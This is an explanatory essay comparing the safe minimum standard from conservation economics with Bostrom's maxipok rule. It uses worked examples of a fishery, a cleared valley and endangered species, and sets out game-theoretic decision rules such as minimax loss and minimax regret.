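# The safe minimum standard and maxipok: two rules for avoiding irreversible loss

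## Two rules for avoiding irreversible loss

The safe minimum standard and maxipok are rules for decisions about actions that bring a gain now but carry a small chance of irreversible loss. The safe minimum standard comes from conservation economics, where the loss is usually that of a species, a soil or a store of groundwater. Maxipok comes from moral philosophy and concerns the loss of humanity's future.

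The decision to test the first atomic bomb, in July 1945, was of this form. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, needed the test to find out whether the weapon worked. But there was some concern that the explosion would start a runaway chain of nuclear reactions and ignite the atmosphere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study of this possibility before the test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the decision had to be made on what was known then.

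Someone applying the safe minimum standard to the test would treat the atmosphere as a resource that society must keep out of danger, and would call off the test unless doing so cost more than society could tolerate. Someone applying maxipok would choose between testing and not testing according to which gave humanity the higher probability of coming through with its future intact. That would not necessarily mean calling off the test, since doing so might also change the chance of catastrophe, for instance by affecting which country had the weapon first.

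### Who proposed the rules, and for whom

The safe minimum standard is the rule that society should keep a resource above the level where its loss may become irreversible, unless the cost is intolerably high. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, set it out in his book *Resource Conservation* (1952). *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997) traces his interest in the problem to a 1938 article on land conservation.

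A plainer version appeared a year before the book. In *Dollars and Sense in Conservation*, a forty-page circular for California farmers, Ciriacy-Wantrup (1951) explained that some renewable resources have a "danger zone" (the book's "critical zone"). He wrote that public policy, which farmers could influence as voters, should at least keep resources from falling below this zone, for example by capping the amount of water that users pump from a basin each season. Once a country had secured this minimum, it could ask whether further conservation would pay.

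Richard Bishop, who studied the endangered California condor at Berkeley with advice from Ciriacy-Wantrup, gave the rule the wording that most later economists have used. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop 1978) called for society to avoid extinctions "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". The "unless" clause is the cost exception. The idea came partly from Ciriacy-Wantrup, who from 1967 on compared the public's decision with that of a householder who buys fire insurance when the premium is small but may go without when it is very high. Society, through its public institutions, has to decide what cost is too high. The economist's job, according to *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977), is to estimate the cost and help people see it in proportion.

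Neither man confined this way of thinking to wildlife. Bishop counted the economist Allen Kneese's argument about nuclear power as one of its applications, with long-lived radioactive waste as something harmful that society adds to the environment and cannot take back.

Maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", is Bostrom's rule of thumb for altruists. An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as an event that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently destroys its potential. Bostrom named and stated the rule in *Existential Risks* (2002), though writers often date it to his 2013 article, which restated it and defended it more fully on the basis of how much value a long future could hold.

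Maxipok is also intended for different users. Bostrom addressed people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", such as a donor deciding which cause to support. He offered the rule as an aid to setting priorities, not as a way to settle obligations to friends or set fishing quotas. He denied that it was a principle of absolute validity, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end.

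### Losses that nobody can undo

A loss is irreversible when no later effort can restore what is gone. Ciriacy-Wantrup's example was the passenger pigeon, which no change of policy could bring back after the last breeding birds had died. By contrast, if a government leaves the oil under a nature reserve in the ground this year, another government can drill for it in twenty years, so the only loss is from the delay. A government that protects the condor's nesting grounds can therefore still decide later to drill beneath them, but a decision to sacrifice the condor for the oil, as Bishop (1972) put it in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, "would be binding on all future generations".

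The two rules define irreversible loss slightly differently. Ciriacy-Wantrup included resources that people could restore only at great cost, such as farmland cut up by gullies. Bostrom's definition covers only permanent losses on the scale of the whole species. In 2002 he classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style regime as "endurable", horrible as either would be, because humanity could eventually recover. A stable world government that blocked technological progress forever would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

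New technology can change which losses are irreversible. Bishop acknowledged in 1977 that genetic engineers might one day re-create extinct species, but said they could never re-create a species that nobody had known existed. He used an estimate that about 8.5 million of the earth's 10 million species and subspecies were still undiscovered.

### Known and unknown probabilities

Economists distinguish risk from Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight. A person who bets on a fair die faces risk, because each of the six outcomes has a known probability of one in six. A fire insurer also faces risk, because it can estimate the probability of a fire fairly accurately from records of thousands of houses. Under Knightian uncertainty, the possible outcomes may be known but their probabilities are not. A seed company might know exactly how a new crop disease would affect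 its sales but have no basis for estimating how likely the disease is.

Bishop argued that the problem is worse with endangered species because people cannot even list the possible outcomes. Some American states had paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which people considered pests, before medical researchers became interested in using them to detect bacterial toxins. Chemists had screened about 2 percent of the roughly 200,000 species of flowering plant for alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes morphine and quinine, and had already found a thousand alkaloids. Nobody could have listed what the other 98 percent might contain or estimated the odds of finding it.

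Bostrom uses probability in another sense, to mean roughly the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the present evidence. An event can therefore have a probability even when there are no past cases to count. He gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives inside. In this sense, the 1945 test carried a risk of destroying the atmosphere, although the disaster was physically impossible.

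Such confidence must allow for the chance that the experts have made a mistake, and Bostrom points out that this chance can account for most of the total risk. Suppose a study puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion, but one such study in a thousand contains a serious error. Suppose also that when a study does contain such an error, the true probability is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then contributes a probability of one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure.

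### Four other ways of choosing

Several older methods of decision serve as points of comparison for both rules, and one invented case is enough to separate them. A company wants to clear a valley, which would bring in $10 million. The valley is the only home of a wild grass related to wheat. If a certain blight ever strikes, breeders can stop it only with a gene from that grass, and without the gene farmers lose $400 million. In millions of dollars, the results are these:

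| | The blight never comes | The blight comes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the valley | +10 | −390 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of blight is 1 percent, clearing the valley has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 390, or a gain of $6 million. If the chance is 5 percent, clearing has an expected loss of $10 million. The two options have equal expected value when the chance is 2.5 percent.

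Cost-benefit analysis means choosing the option with the largest expected benefits net of costs, all valued on one scale. An analyst using it would clear the valley if the chance of blight were below 2.5 percent and leave it alone if the chance were higher. The method requires probabilities and a price for everything at stake. Under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can say whether the chance is 1 percent or 5, it can't determine whether to clear the valley. Prices can be missing too. Bishop could estimate that leaving the condor's habitat undeveloped would cost the United States about $3 million a year, mostly from forgone oil. He had no comparable way to price what the bird might contribute to science a century later.

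Maximin is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. The worst result of clearing the valley is a loss of $390 million and the worst result of leaving it alone is zero, so someone following maximin would leave it alone even if the chance of blight were one in a million. But the size of the gain still matters. If clearing the valley brought in $1 billion, the company and the farmers together would be $600 million ahead even with the blight, so someone following maximin would clear it.

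Strict precaution forbids an action that might cause grave irreversible harm, however much society gives up by forbidding it, so the valley stays as it is whether the gain is $10 million or $1 billion.

Under the safe minimum standard, society also starts by keeping the grass, but then considers what that costs. Few countries would find a loss of $10 million intolerable. A poor country might well find a loss of $1 billion intolerable, and it would then be free to clear the valley. Maxipok doesn't rank the options here if even the worst blight would leave humanity's long-term prospects unchanged.

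Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin because the two have similar names and both focus on disasters. Physicists have described a process called vacuum decay that could in principle begin in a remote galaxy and destroy the Earth without warning. No human action can rule it out, so extinction is a possible result of every action. A follower of maximin must therefore pick the action that turns out best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom concluded would mean throwing a party. A follower of maxipok instead compares how probable extinction is under each action, and those probabilities differ.

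### A limit and a quantity to maximize

Under both the safe minimum standard and maxipok, the decision-maker deals with irreversible loss separately, before weighing other costs and benefits. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the extinction of a species, or of humanity.

The two rules otherwise differ in structure. The safe minimum standard is a limit with an exception. While a resource is safely above the limit, society may choose on other grounds, such as income or convenience. When the resource is in danger, society must protect it unless the cost becomes intolerable. Maxipok has no level of safety that counts as enough and no limit on cost. Its threshold applies to outcomes instead. Every future without an existential catastrophe counts as OK, even if it falls far short of the best, and the rule is to maximize the probability of getting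 one of these futures. This is why Bostrom in 2002 called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that accepts a good enough outcome.

Suppose two policies differ only in their cost and in the chance of existential catastrophe. The chance is 1 percent under the cheaper policy and 0.9 percent under the other, which would leave the world much poorer for a century. Maxipok favours the second policy, and would still favour it if the chance were 0.99 percent. Somebody applying the safe minimum standard must first decide whether a 1 percent chance exceeds the safe limit and, if it does, whether a century of lower incomes is too much to ask of people. Users of maxipok must therefore estimate how every available action changes the probability of catastrophe. Users of the safe minimum standard can often do without that estimate, but they must decide how much risk is safe and what cost is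 too high.

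## The threshold that the safe minimum standard protects

The safe minimum standard applies to renewable resources such as fish, forests, soils and groundwater, which people can use indefinitely if they do not deplete them too far. It allows some depletion. Ciriacy-Wantrup told California farmers that it was seldom economical to keep a virgin soil at its original fertility, and that a farmer who only slowed the decline was practising conservation. To apply the standard, users must estimate roughly the point beyond which depletion can no longer be reversed at an acceptable cost.

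### A worked example

Suppose that a lake can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of a slow-growing fish that lives nowhere else and does not breed in captivity. If the stock falls below 100 tonnes, the fish are too scattered to find mates, and the stock shrinks even when nobody is fishing. A simple equation with these properties gives the yearly growth, in tonnes, of a stock of *n* tonnes:

growth = 0.05 × *n* × (*n*/100 − 1) × (1 − *n*/1,000)

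The first bracket turns negative when the stock is below 100 tonnes, and the second falls to zero when the lake is full.

Now suppose the government wants a stock of 500 tonnes and will close the fishery until the fish reach it. How long this takes depends on how far the stock has fallen.

| Stock when fishing stops (tonnes) | Growth at that stock (tonnes a year) | Years until the stock reaches 500 tonnes |
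|---|---|---|
| 300 | 21 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 8 | 13.5 |
| 160 | 4 | 20.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 39.3 |
| 101 | 0.05 | 102.5 |
| 90 | −0.4 | never |

If patrols and support for out-of-work fishers cost $1 million a year, the last column also gives the cost of recovery in millions of dollars. Suppose the country is willing to spend at most $20 million to bring the fish back. Recovery then stops being worthwhile once the stock falls below a threshold just above 160 tonnes.

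However, nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. The biologists estimate that mating fails at 100 tonnes, but the true figure might be as high as 150. Using 150 in the equation raises the threshold from just above 160 tonnes to just above 230. The range between these two thresholds is the critical zone, where further fishing may or may not push the stock past the point of affordable recovery. The safe minimum standard is the upper edge of this zone, so the government should keep at least about 230 tonnes of fish in the lake.

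In *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (2000), Seidl and Tisdell went back to Ciriacy-Wantrup's book and drew his idea in the same way. In their diagram, the cost of reversal rises as the stock falls, the threshold marks the point where reversal becomes uneconomic, and the critical zone begins immediately above it. Because the threshold is uncertain, the upper edge of the zone is too, so a cautious society might leave some extra room.

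### Economic and biological irreversibility

The example has two thresholds for irreversible loss. Below 100 tonnes the loss is biologically irreversible, because no amount of money will bring the fish back. Between 100 and about 160 tonnes the fish could recover, but the loss is economically irreversible because recovery costs more than the country will pay.

A shrinking stock reaches the economic threshold before the biological one because recovery gets more expensive as the stock approaches the biological threshold. At 300 tonnes, the stock recovers mostly through its own growth. At 101 tonnes, it grows by only about 50 kilograms in the first year, and the closure lasts more than a century. The cost rises without limit as the stock nears 100 tonnes, so before recovery becomes impossible, the cost will exceed any sum a country might be willing to spend.

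Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard mainly concerns the economic threshold. He wrote in his book that economic irreversibility depends on "technology, wants, and social institutions", so a change in any of these can move the threshold. If satellite tracking of boats halved the cost of patrols and the other costs of closure fell as much, the country could afford a 40-year closure, and the threshold would drop to about 120 tonnes. As a real example, Ciriacy-Wantrup cited some American farmers who had abandoned soils because restoring them cost too much, and cultivated them again years later when crop prices rose.

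Biologists can in principle find the biological threshold without asking what people value. The economic threshold also depends on how much people care about the resource and how much they can pay, which is why Seidl and Tisdell called it a normative matter. A poorer country with $6 million to spend on the same lake would reach its threshold at about 300 tonnes.

The same change can be irreversible for some people and reversible for others. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argued that a change is always irreversible for a particular party, given that party's lifetime and resources. In their example, the Tanzanian government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country can eventually get the land back, but the smallholders who farmed it will not live to see that. Anyone setting a safe minimum standard therefore has to decide whose ability to recover counts.

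### Practices and conditions

The 230-tonne figure makes the example easy to follow, but Ciriacy-Wantrup thought a single number was usually a poor way to state a standard because physical conditions vary too much from place to place. Farms also grow many crops on the same soil, and he saw little practical use in setting a maximum for the combined harvest in calories or tonnes of dry matter.

He preferred to state the standard as a condition to maintain or a practice to follow. A condition for soil might be that no gullies form, or that erosion stays below a set number of cubic feet per acre each year. A practice might be ploughing along a hill's contours, leaving a certain number of seed trees on each acre of felled forest, or capping wells properly so that pollution cannot reach the groundwater. He valued practices mainly because they could be adapted to local conditions.

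The California condor shows why a standard based on habitat can work better than one based on population size. In 1972 Bishop put the known population at about 60 birds, but nobody could say with confidence how many the species needed. Biologists knew that condors needed undisturbed nests at their traditional sites and fed largely on dead cattle from the ranches around the San Joaquin Valley. A government could prevent drilling near the nests and limit building on the grazing land without first settling on a safe number of birds. American agencies apply standards of this kind when they designate critical habitat for an endangered species.

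Seidl and Tisdell note that traditional communities often manage shared resources in the same way. Their rules tend to govern how, when and where members may fish or graze, and rarely limit how much each may take. Compliance with such rules is easier to check than the total catch, but the stock can keep falling even when every boat uses the permitted net, so someone still has to monitor the stock.

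### Meeting the standard at least cost

In a passage that Seidl and Tisdell quote, Ciriacy-Wantrup required that the standard "be realized with minimum total social costs". Meeting this requirement takes cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to protect the fish. It is less demanding than cost-benefit analysis because the analyst does not have to put a price on the fish.

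Bishop proposed measuring the social cost of protecting the condor's habitat by the extra cost of getting the same goods elsewhere. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and deliver from the habitat and $12 from the next-best source. Protecting the bird then costs $2 a barrel, even though the oil might sell for much more than that. He also warned against counting every measure that helps the condor as a cost of saving it. If a county would have restricted building on a hillside anyway to protect its water supply, that restriction is not a cost of saving the bird.

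The cheapest measure may be to remove a rule that encourages depletion. On the western ranges, banks often accepted livestock as security and based the size of a loan on the number of animals. According to Ciriacy-Wantrup, they might therefore object when a rancher wanted to reduce the herd, even though the animals were losing weight on overgrazed land and the bank's security was losing value. Changing the lending practice would help the grass, the rancher and the bank. Because of examples like this, he thought a government should examine taxes, leases and credit before concluding that conservation was expensive.

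### Is early protection cheap?

Ciriacy-Wantrup's case for the standard assumes that early protection costs little compared with the possible loss. In 1951 he called the costs "moderate" and accepted that some of the effort would later prove unnecessary. According to Bishop, he claimed that if society acts in time and with the right tools, the costs are small in absolute terms and small compared with the losses avoided and with national spending on defence and public health. The comparison with defence suggests that a rich country can afford the standard, but only the comparison with the losses shows that it should pay. Bishop added that the claim covers only damage that people cause, since holding back a natural decline could cost a great deal.

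The assumption easily holds in the lake. Suppose the stock is at 230 tonnes and the fish sell for $10,000 a tonne. Keeping the standard costs $700,000, the value of the one extra catch of 70 tonnes that would reduce the stock to 160 tonnes. Failing to keep it puts at risk a fishery that the country values at $20 million. A larger stock also grows faster. If mating fails only below 100 tonnes, fishers can take about 12 tonnes a year indefinitely from a stock of 230 tonnes, but only 4 tonnes a year from a stock of 160.

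Protection is less cost-effective when people want to replace the resource with something else. For example, the cost of forgoing the oil in the condor's habitat lasted as long as the protection did.

The size of the possible loss is harder to establish. Ciriacy-Wantrup compared society to a farmer who rejects the plan with the highest expected profit because it could bankrupt him, and chooses one that leaves more room to adjust when prices change. A country that destroys its soils or forests loses this flexibility, and Ciriacy-Wantrup believed that some earlier civilizations had stagnated or perished after becoming too specialized. He admitted that nobody could be sure that losing any given area of farmland would threaten a nation's prosperity. The historical argument therefore supports caution about very large-scale depletion, but it doesn't show that each soil or species is worth the cost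 of protecting it.

Some economists estimate much smaller losses for single species. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, discuss an estimate by David Simpson and Amy Craft that one more species is worth only about $33,000 to drug research, even on assumptions that favour a high value. There are millions of species, so researchers can usually do without any particular one. But the figure covers only medicines. Bishop and Scott stress that crops also depend on wild relatives and on the creatures that keep soil fertile, and that losing these could cause catastrophic crop failures. They regard the size of the loss as deeply uncertain. That seems fair, but it leaves the assumption unproven.

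Seidl and Tisdell question the other half of the comparison, the low cost of protection. When Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote, conservation problems were mostly local, and he could assume that most land and water already met the standard. A government adopting it would therefore have had to interfere with relatively few people. Today's environmental problems are often global, and Seidl and Tisdell suspect that meeting the standard has become much more expensive, though they give no figures for the increase.

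Their point is serious, but Ciriacy-Wantrup had claimed only that protection was cheap if it came in time. The fishery needs only a catch limit at 230 tonnes, but a 39-year closure at 120 tonnes. His argument from small costs no longer applies to a resource already deep in its critical zone, where the decision depends much more on the cost exception.

### What happens if planners treat the threshold as known

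Seidl and Tisdell's other main complaint is that several later economists wrote as if planners could calculate the threshold and then run the resource down to it. That assumption removes the reason for a critical zone. A manager who treated 160 tonnes as exact might allow fishing until 161 tonnes were left. If mating failed below 150 tonnes, recovery from there would take about 60 years and cost three times what the country was willing to pay.

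The ordinary method of maximizing net benefits makes this mistake more likely. Seidl and Tisdell describe an analysis by the economists Charles Perrings and David Pearce of cases where environmental damage jumps suddenly at a threshold. Until that point, each additional bit of economic activity does more good than harm, so maximizing net benefits means going almost up to the threshold. That is sensible if planners know exactly where the threshold is, but a small error can cause the loss they meant to avoid. Perrings and Pearce concluded that society has to choose a margin of safety on ethical grounds, because the calculation cannot provide one.

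The same difficulty affects the minimum viable population, a popular basis for wildlife standards. This is the smallest population that has a given chance of surviving for a given time, and some authors have treated it as the safe minimum standard for a species. Calculating it requires data on factors such as inbreeding, birth and death rates, and the frequency of bad years, all of which differ between populations. Seidl and Tisdell concluded that in most cases nobody can determine it. An estimate can still help a government decide how cautious to be, as long as the government doesn't treat it as permission to let the population fall that low.

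Planetary boundaries extend the idea from single species to the whole Earth. They are proposed limits for nine processes that keep the planet stable, including the climate, the flow of fresh water and the acidity of the oceans. *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making* (Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues, 2016) proposed using these limits as working thresholds in economic decisions. Governments could weigh costs and benefits in the usual way as long as the economy stayed inside the boundaries. The proposal has the same problem of the unknown threshold, because scientists lacked long-term data and reliable ways to forecast abrupt changes, and did not agree on how to measure the boundaries.

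According to the Planetary Health Check (2026), an assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, humanity has now crossed seven of the nine boundaries. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that changes to land, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk, which resembles Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone. Climate change, damage to living ecosystems, disruption of nutrient cycles and pollution by synthetic substances are already in a high-risk zone. Crossing a boundary does not prove that the damage is irreversible, but governments have missed the chance to act on these seven processes while they were still within safe limits, when Ciriacy-Wantrup expected protection to be cheap.

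## The game-theory argument for the standard

Even if early protection is cheap, that alone does not justify paying to protect a species that may never prove useful. Ciriacy-Wantrup wanted a justification that would hold even when nobody knew the probability of a loss, and he looked for it in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other players do. In a passage that Bishop and Scott quote, he compared conservation to a game of "man playing against nature". Society decides whether to protect a resource, and the state of the world then determines whether the resource matters.

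### Bishop's derivation and his doubts about it

Under the minimax loss rule, society chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. This is the maximin rule from the valley example, stated in losses instead of gains.

Suppose that protecting a species costs a known sum whatever happens later. That sum is then the largest possible loss from protecting it. The largest possible loss from extinction is the value of whatever the species would have provided in the worst case. Society should therefore protect the species unless protection costs more than the worst loss from extinction, a rule that requires no probability estimates.

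Bishop set out this argument in 1977 and immediately raised two objections to it. He thought the rule was far too cautious. If the largest possible loss from the condor's extinction were $300 million, society would have to spend up to $299,999,999 to prevent it, however unlikely the loss. People who drive cars or start businesses accept some chance of a large loss when avoiding it would mean giving up too much, and governments do the same in defence and public health.

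He also doubted that anybody could supply the figures that game theorists assume they have. Nobody can say whether an expensive rescue of the condor is the minimax choice without knowing how large a loss its extinction could cause.

Bishop responded by adding the cost exception. He argued that neither objection matters much when protection is cheap. Paying a little to avoid a possible disaster is not overcautious, and society can be fairly confident that the worst loss exceeds a small cost without knowing how large that loss is. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives little reason to choose minimax loss in particular, since almost any cautious rule would favour cheap protection against a huge loss. Bishop no longer relied on minimax when protection was expensive, which is when society most needs guidance.

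Treating nature as an opponent is also a problem. A chess player should prepare for the most damaging reply because the other player is looking for it. Nature isn't trying to hurt anyone, as Bishop and Scott acknowledge, so there is no special reason to expect the worst case.

### Two games with opposite answers

Bishop later found a more serious fault in his own derivation. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, showed that minimax loss gives opposite answers in two equally plausible games about an endangered species. Rogers and Sinden (1993), in *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices*, set out both games as tables of losses. The versions below count the development benefits that society gives up as a cost of preservation. This adds the same amount to every entry in their tables, so it changes no decision.

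Let *y* be the cost of preserving the species and *x* the value of a cure it might provide, with *x* greater than *y*. In the insurance game, people know that the species could cure a certain disease but not whether the disease will ever appear.

| Insurance game | The disease never appears | The disease appears | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the species die out | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| Preserve it | *y* | *y* | *y* |

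Someone following minimax loss preserves the species, because *y* is less than *x*. The choice about the valley with the wild wheat grass was a game of this kind.

In the lottery game, the disease is already here, but nobody knows whether the species holds a cure. A negative loss is a gain.

| Lottery game | The species holds no cure | The species holds a cure | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the species die out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
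| Preserve it | *y* | *y* − *x* | *y* |

Extinction now adds nothing to society's losses, since people were already living with the disease. Money spent on preservation might be wasted. Someone following minimax loss therefore always lets the species die out, even if preserving it costs one dollar and the cure would be worth $300 billion.

The answers differ because preservation is the safe choice in the insurance game and a gamble in the lottery game. A person who always minimized the largest loss would buy fire insurance at almost any price below the value of the house, but would never buy a lottery ticket.

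Rogers and Sinden thought neither game described the problem better. A real species may well fit both games, since it could help with diseases people already have and with ones that have not appeared yet. Ready and Bishop concluded that the standard, although intuitively appealing, "cannot be motivated by game theory".

### Palmini's repair

Palmini (1999), in *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, argued that the fault lay in minimax loss, not in game theory. The two tables differ only in the column where the species matters, and subtracting *x* from both entries in that column of the insurance game produces the lottery game. Society receives this benefit whichever option it chooses, so it should not affect the choice. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should not change their mind on hearing that they will receive $100 if it rains, with or without the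 umbrella. The mathematician John Milnor had made this a formal condition on decision rules, which Palmini calls bonus invariance, and minimax loss violates it.

Palmini proposed minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between the result society gets and the best result it could have had in the same circumstances. If the species turns out to matter, preserving it is best, and letting it die out brings a regret of *x* − *y*. If the species turns out not to matter, letting it die out is best, and preserving it brings a regret of *y*. These figures are the same in both games because subtracting *x* from both options doesn't change the gap between them.

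Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Society should therefore preserve the species when *y* is less than *x* − *y*, that is, when *x* is more than 2*y*.

Suppose the cure is worth 100. The table shows each decision, with the figure for extinction first and the figure for preservation second.

| | Preservation costs 10 | Preservation costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
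| Minimax loss, insurance game | Preserve (100 against 10) | Preserve (100 against 60) |
| Minimax loss, lottery game | Let it die out (0 against 10) | Let it die out (0 against 60) |
| Minimax regret, both games | Preserve (90 against 10) | Let it die out (40 against 60) |

Minimax regret is also less extreme than the rule Bishop criticized. If the possible loss were $300 million, society would spend up to $150 million on the condor instead of $299,999,999. Palmini noted that the resulting standard is not absolute, since a species can lose its protection if the benefits of development are large enough.

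According to Palmini, minimax regret also moves the burden of argument from preservationists to developers. That is plausible when the possible loss is very large. A developer would have to show that even the worst loss was less than twice the benefit of the project. For a species with modest prospects, though, preservationists would have to show that it might be worth more than twice the cost of saving it. That is harder than what they would have to show under minimax loss in the insurance game.

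In these games, minimax regret leads to the same choices as assuming a 50 percent chance that the species will matter. Under that assumption, the expected loss from extinction is *x*/2, so a cost-benefit analyst would preserve the species when *x* is more than 2*y*, the same factor of two. Fifty percent seems a very high chance for one obscure plant among hundreds of thousands.

### Why not just assume equal odds?

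Bishop and Scott use the example of a dam to show what is wrong with giving every outcome an equal probability when the real probabilities are unknown, even if this seems simpler and the two methods give the same answer. The dam will cool the river below it, and a fish that lives there cannot spawn if the water gets too cold. Nobody can predict whether the water will get that cold, or whether shifting sediment will create new spawning grounds further downstream, where the water is warmer.

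An analyst could list two outcomes, extinction and survival, and give each a probability of one half. But the analyst could equally split survival into two outcomes, one in which the water stays warm enough for the fish and one in which the fish moves to the new grounds. If all three outcomes are given equal probability, the probability of extinction falls to one third. Stopping the dam is then worthwhile only if the loss from extinction is more than three times the cost of protection, rather than twice, even though nothing about the river has changed.

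Minimax regret avoids this problem. Splitting survival into two outcomes adds a column to the table but no new regret values, so the threshold stays at twice the cost.

However, minimax regret has a different fault, which appears when society has more than two options. In the insurance game with a cure worth 100, suppose that preservation costs 40. The largest regret is 60 for extinction and 40 for preservation, so society preserves the species. Now suppose a developer offers a bigger project that would also drain a nearby marsh. It would earn 30 more than the original, but it would destroy a second useful plant, adding 100 to the losses if the disease appeared.

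| | Regret if the disease never appears | Regret if the disease appears | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the species | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Original project | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Bigger project | 0 | 130 | 130 |

Society now chooses the original project and lets the species die out. Nobody wants the bigger project, but offering it has reversed the choice between the other two options. A developer who understood the rule could exploit this by also proposing a project worse than the one they wanted. Minimax loss does not have this fault, because each option's largest loss does not depend on the other options.

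### Choosing a decision rule

Bishop and Scott defend the cautious rules with a 1972 result from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. Arrow and Hurwicz proposed four conditions for rational choice when people know nothing about the probabilities. They showed that anyone who meets these conditions considers only the best and worst results of each option. Maximin meets the conditions, so extreme caution is not irrational by this test.

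But maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible result, also qualifies. A follower of maximax would let the species die out in the insurance game, hoping the disease never comes, and preserve it in the lottery game, hoping for a cure. Minimax regret does not qualify, because regret depends on how the options compare in each possible situation. Arrow and Hurwicz's result therefore does not support Palmini's version of the argument, and it supports Bishop's original version no more than it supports maximax.

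Seidl and Tisdell concluded that the choice of a decision rule depends on values, and so does the choice of a game. This seems right, although logic rules some things out. Bonus invariance is a good reason to reject minimax loss, regardless of how much one values condors. But a person who rejects minimax loss still has to decide how much a missed opportunity matters compared with a disaster, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Seidl and Tisdell add that people also disagree about what might happen. A game with one table of losses hides these disagreements, which become serious when the decision affects everybody.

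Rogers and Sinden studied 561 hectares of old-growth forest at Chaelundi in New South Wales, Australia, home to 18 threatened and rare species. Leaving the forest unlogged would reduce local sawmills' profits by an estimated $900,000 and eliminate four jobs. Using the insurance game, Rogers and Sinden reasoned that the decision depended on whether losing the species would be worse than losing the money and the jobs. They surveyed residents of two towns in the region about this comparison and found that a majority would give up some regional income to save endangered species.

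Under minimax regret, they would have had to ask whether losing the species was more than twice as bad. Minimax loss in the lottery game would have required logging the forest whatever the residents said, so they would not have needed to ask anyone.

Even rough knowledge of the probabilities can settle some of these disputes. Bishop and Scott describe work by Itzhak Gilboa, David Schmeidler and others on people who can give a range for a probability but not a single figure. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its expected loss at the least favourable probability in the range.

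Suppose the cure is worth 100, preservation costs 10, and the chance that the species will matter is between 5 and 20 percent. In the insurance game, the expected loss from extinction could be as high as 20, so society preserves the species. In the lottery game, preservation could have an expected loss of 5, so society lets the species die out. But if biologists show that the chance is at least 12 percent, preservation has an expected gain of at least 2 in the lottery game, and society preserves the species in both games. The two games lead to different choices only when the range includes the break-even chance, which here is 10 percent.

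### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Both minimax rules, and every use of probabilities so far, require a complete list of what might happen. The horseshoe crab and the unscreened plants showed why people deciding about endangered species do not have one. Bishop and Scott call this nescience and consider it a deeper ignorance than Knightian uncertainty. Under nescience, people know surprises are possible but cannot give meaningful probabilities even to the outcomes they can list.

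Assigning probabilities is hard partly because the probabilities of all outcomes, including unforeseen ones, must add up to one. If an analyst gives the known outcomes a total probability of 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the probability of a surprise, and the analyst has no basis for that figure. The values of the outcomes are just as hard to estimate. Even if scientists suspect that a plant contains a treatment for some cancer, the plant's value depends on when they develop the drug, how common the cancer is by then and what other treatments exist.

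An open-ended list is a particular problem for minimax loss because the rule depends entirely on the worst entry in the table, and someone can always imagine a worse one. A campaigner could suggest that a certain beetle will one day stop a plague that would otherwise kill a billion people, and nobody could prove that it won't. Bishop and Scott accept that the worst consequence anyone can think of is not a good enough basis for a decision.

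The economist Charles Perrings tried to exclude such far-fetched cases. In his method, which Bishop and Scott discuss, decision-makers ask how surprised they would be by each possible loss and set aside those they find unbelievable. They add the largest believable loss, called the "focus loss", to the expected cost of the more predictable effects and compare the total with the project's benefits. If a factory would do $2 million of expected damage to fishing, and the largest believable loss from the extinction of a river clam were $50 million, the factory's benefits would have to exceed $52 million.

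Bishop and Scott doubt that this solves the problem. Somebody still has to put a value on the clam, and what people find believable changes as they learn more. Few people would have believed in penicillin shortly before its discovery. A method based on today's beliefs therefore gives too little weight to keeping options open.

### The standard as a rule of thumb

Bishop and Scott look for an alternative in bounded rationality, an idea from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that the human mind is too limited to solve most real problems completely, so people simplify them, often by following rules of thumb. This can be a rational use of limited time and information. Bishop and Scott suggest that the safe minimum standard could be such a rule. Governments would use markets and cost-benefit analysis for routine decisions, and turn to the standard only when a decision threatened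 a species' survival.

They offer this as a suggestion and admit that no full theory of choice under nescience exists yet. Simon described how people behave, whereas justifying the standard requires an argument about how they should behave. People also tend to trust rules of thumb that have worked many times. A sailor who judges the weather by the evening sky finds out the next day whether the rule was right. But nobody finds out what an extinct species would have been worth, so governments can't learn from experience whether the standard is too strict or too lenient.

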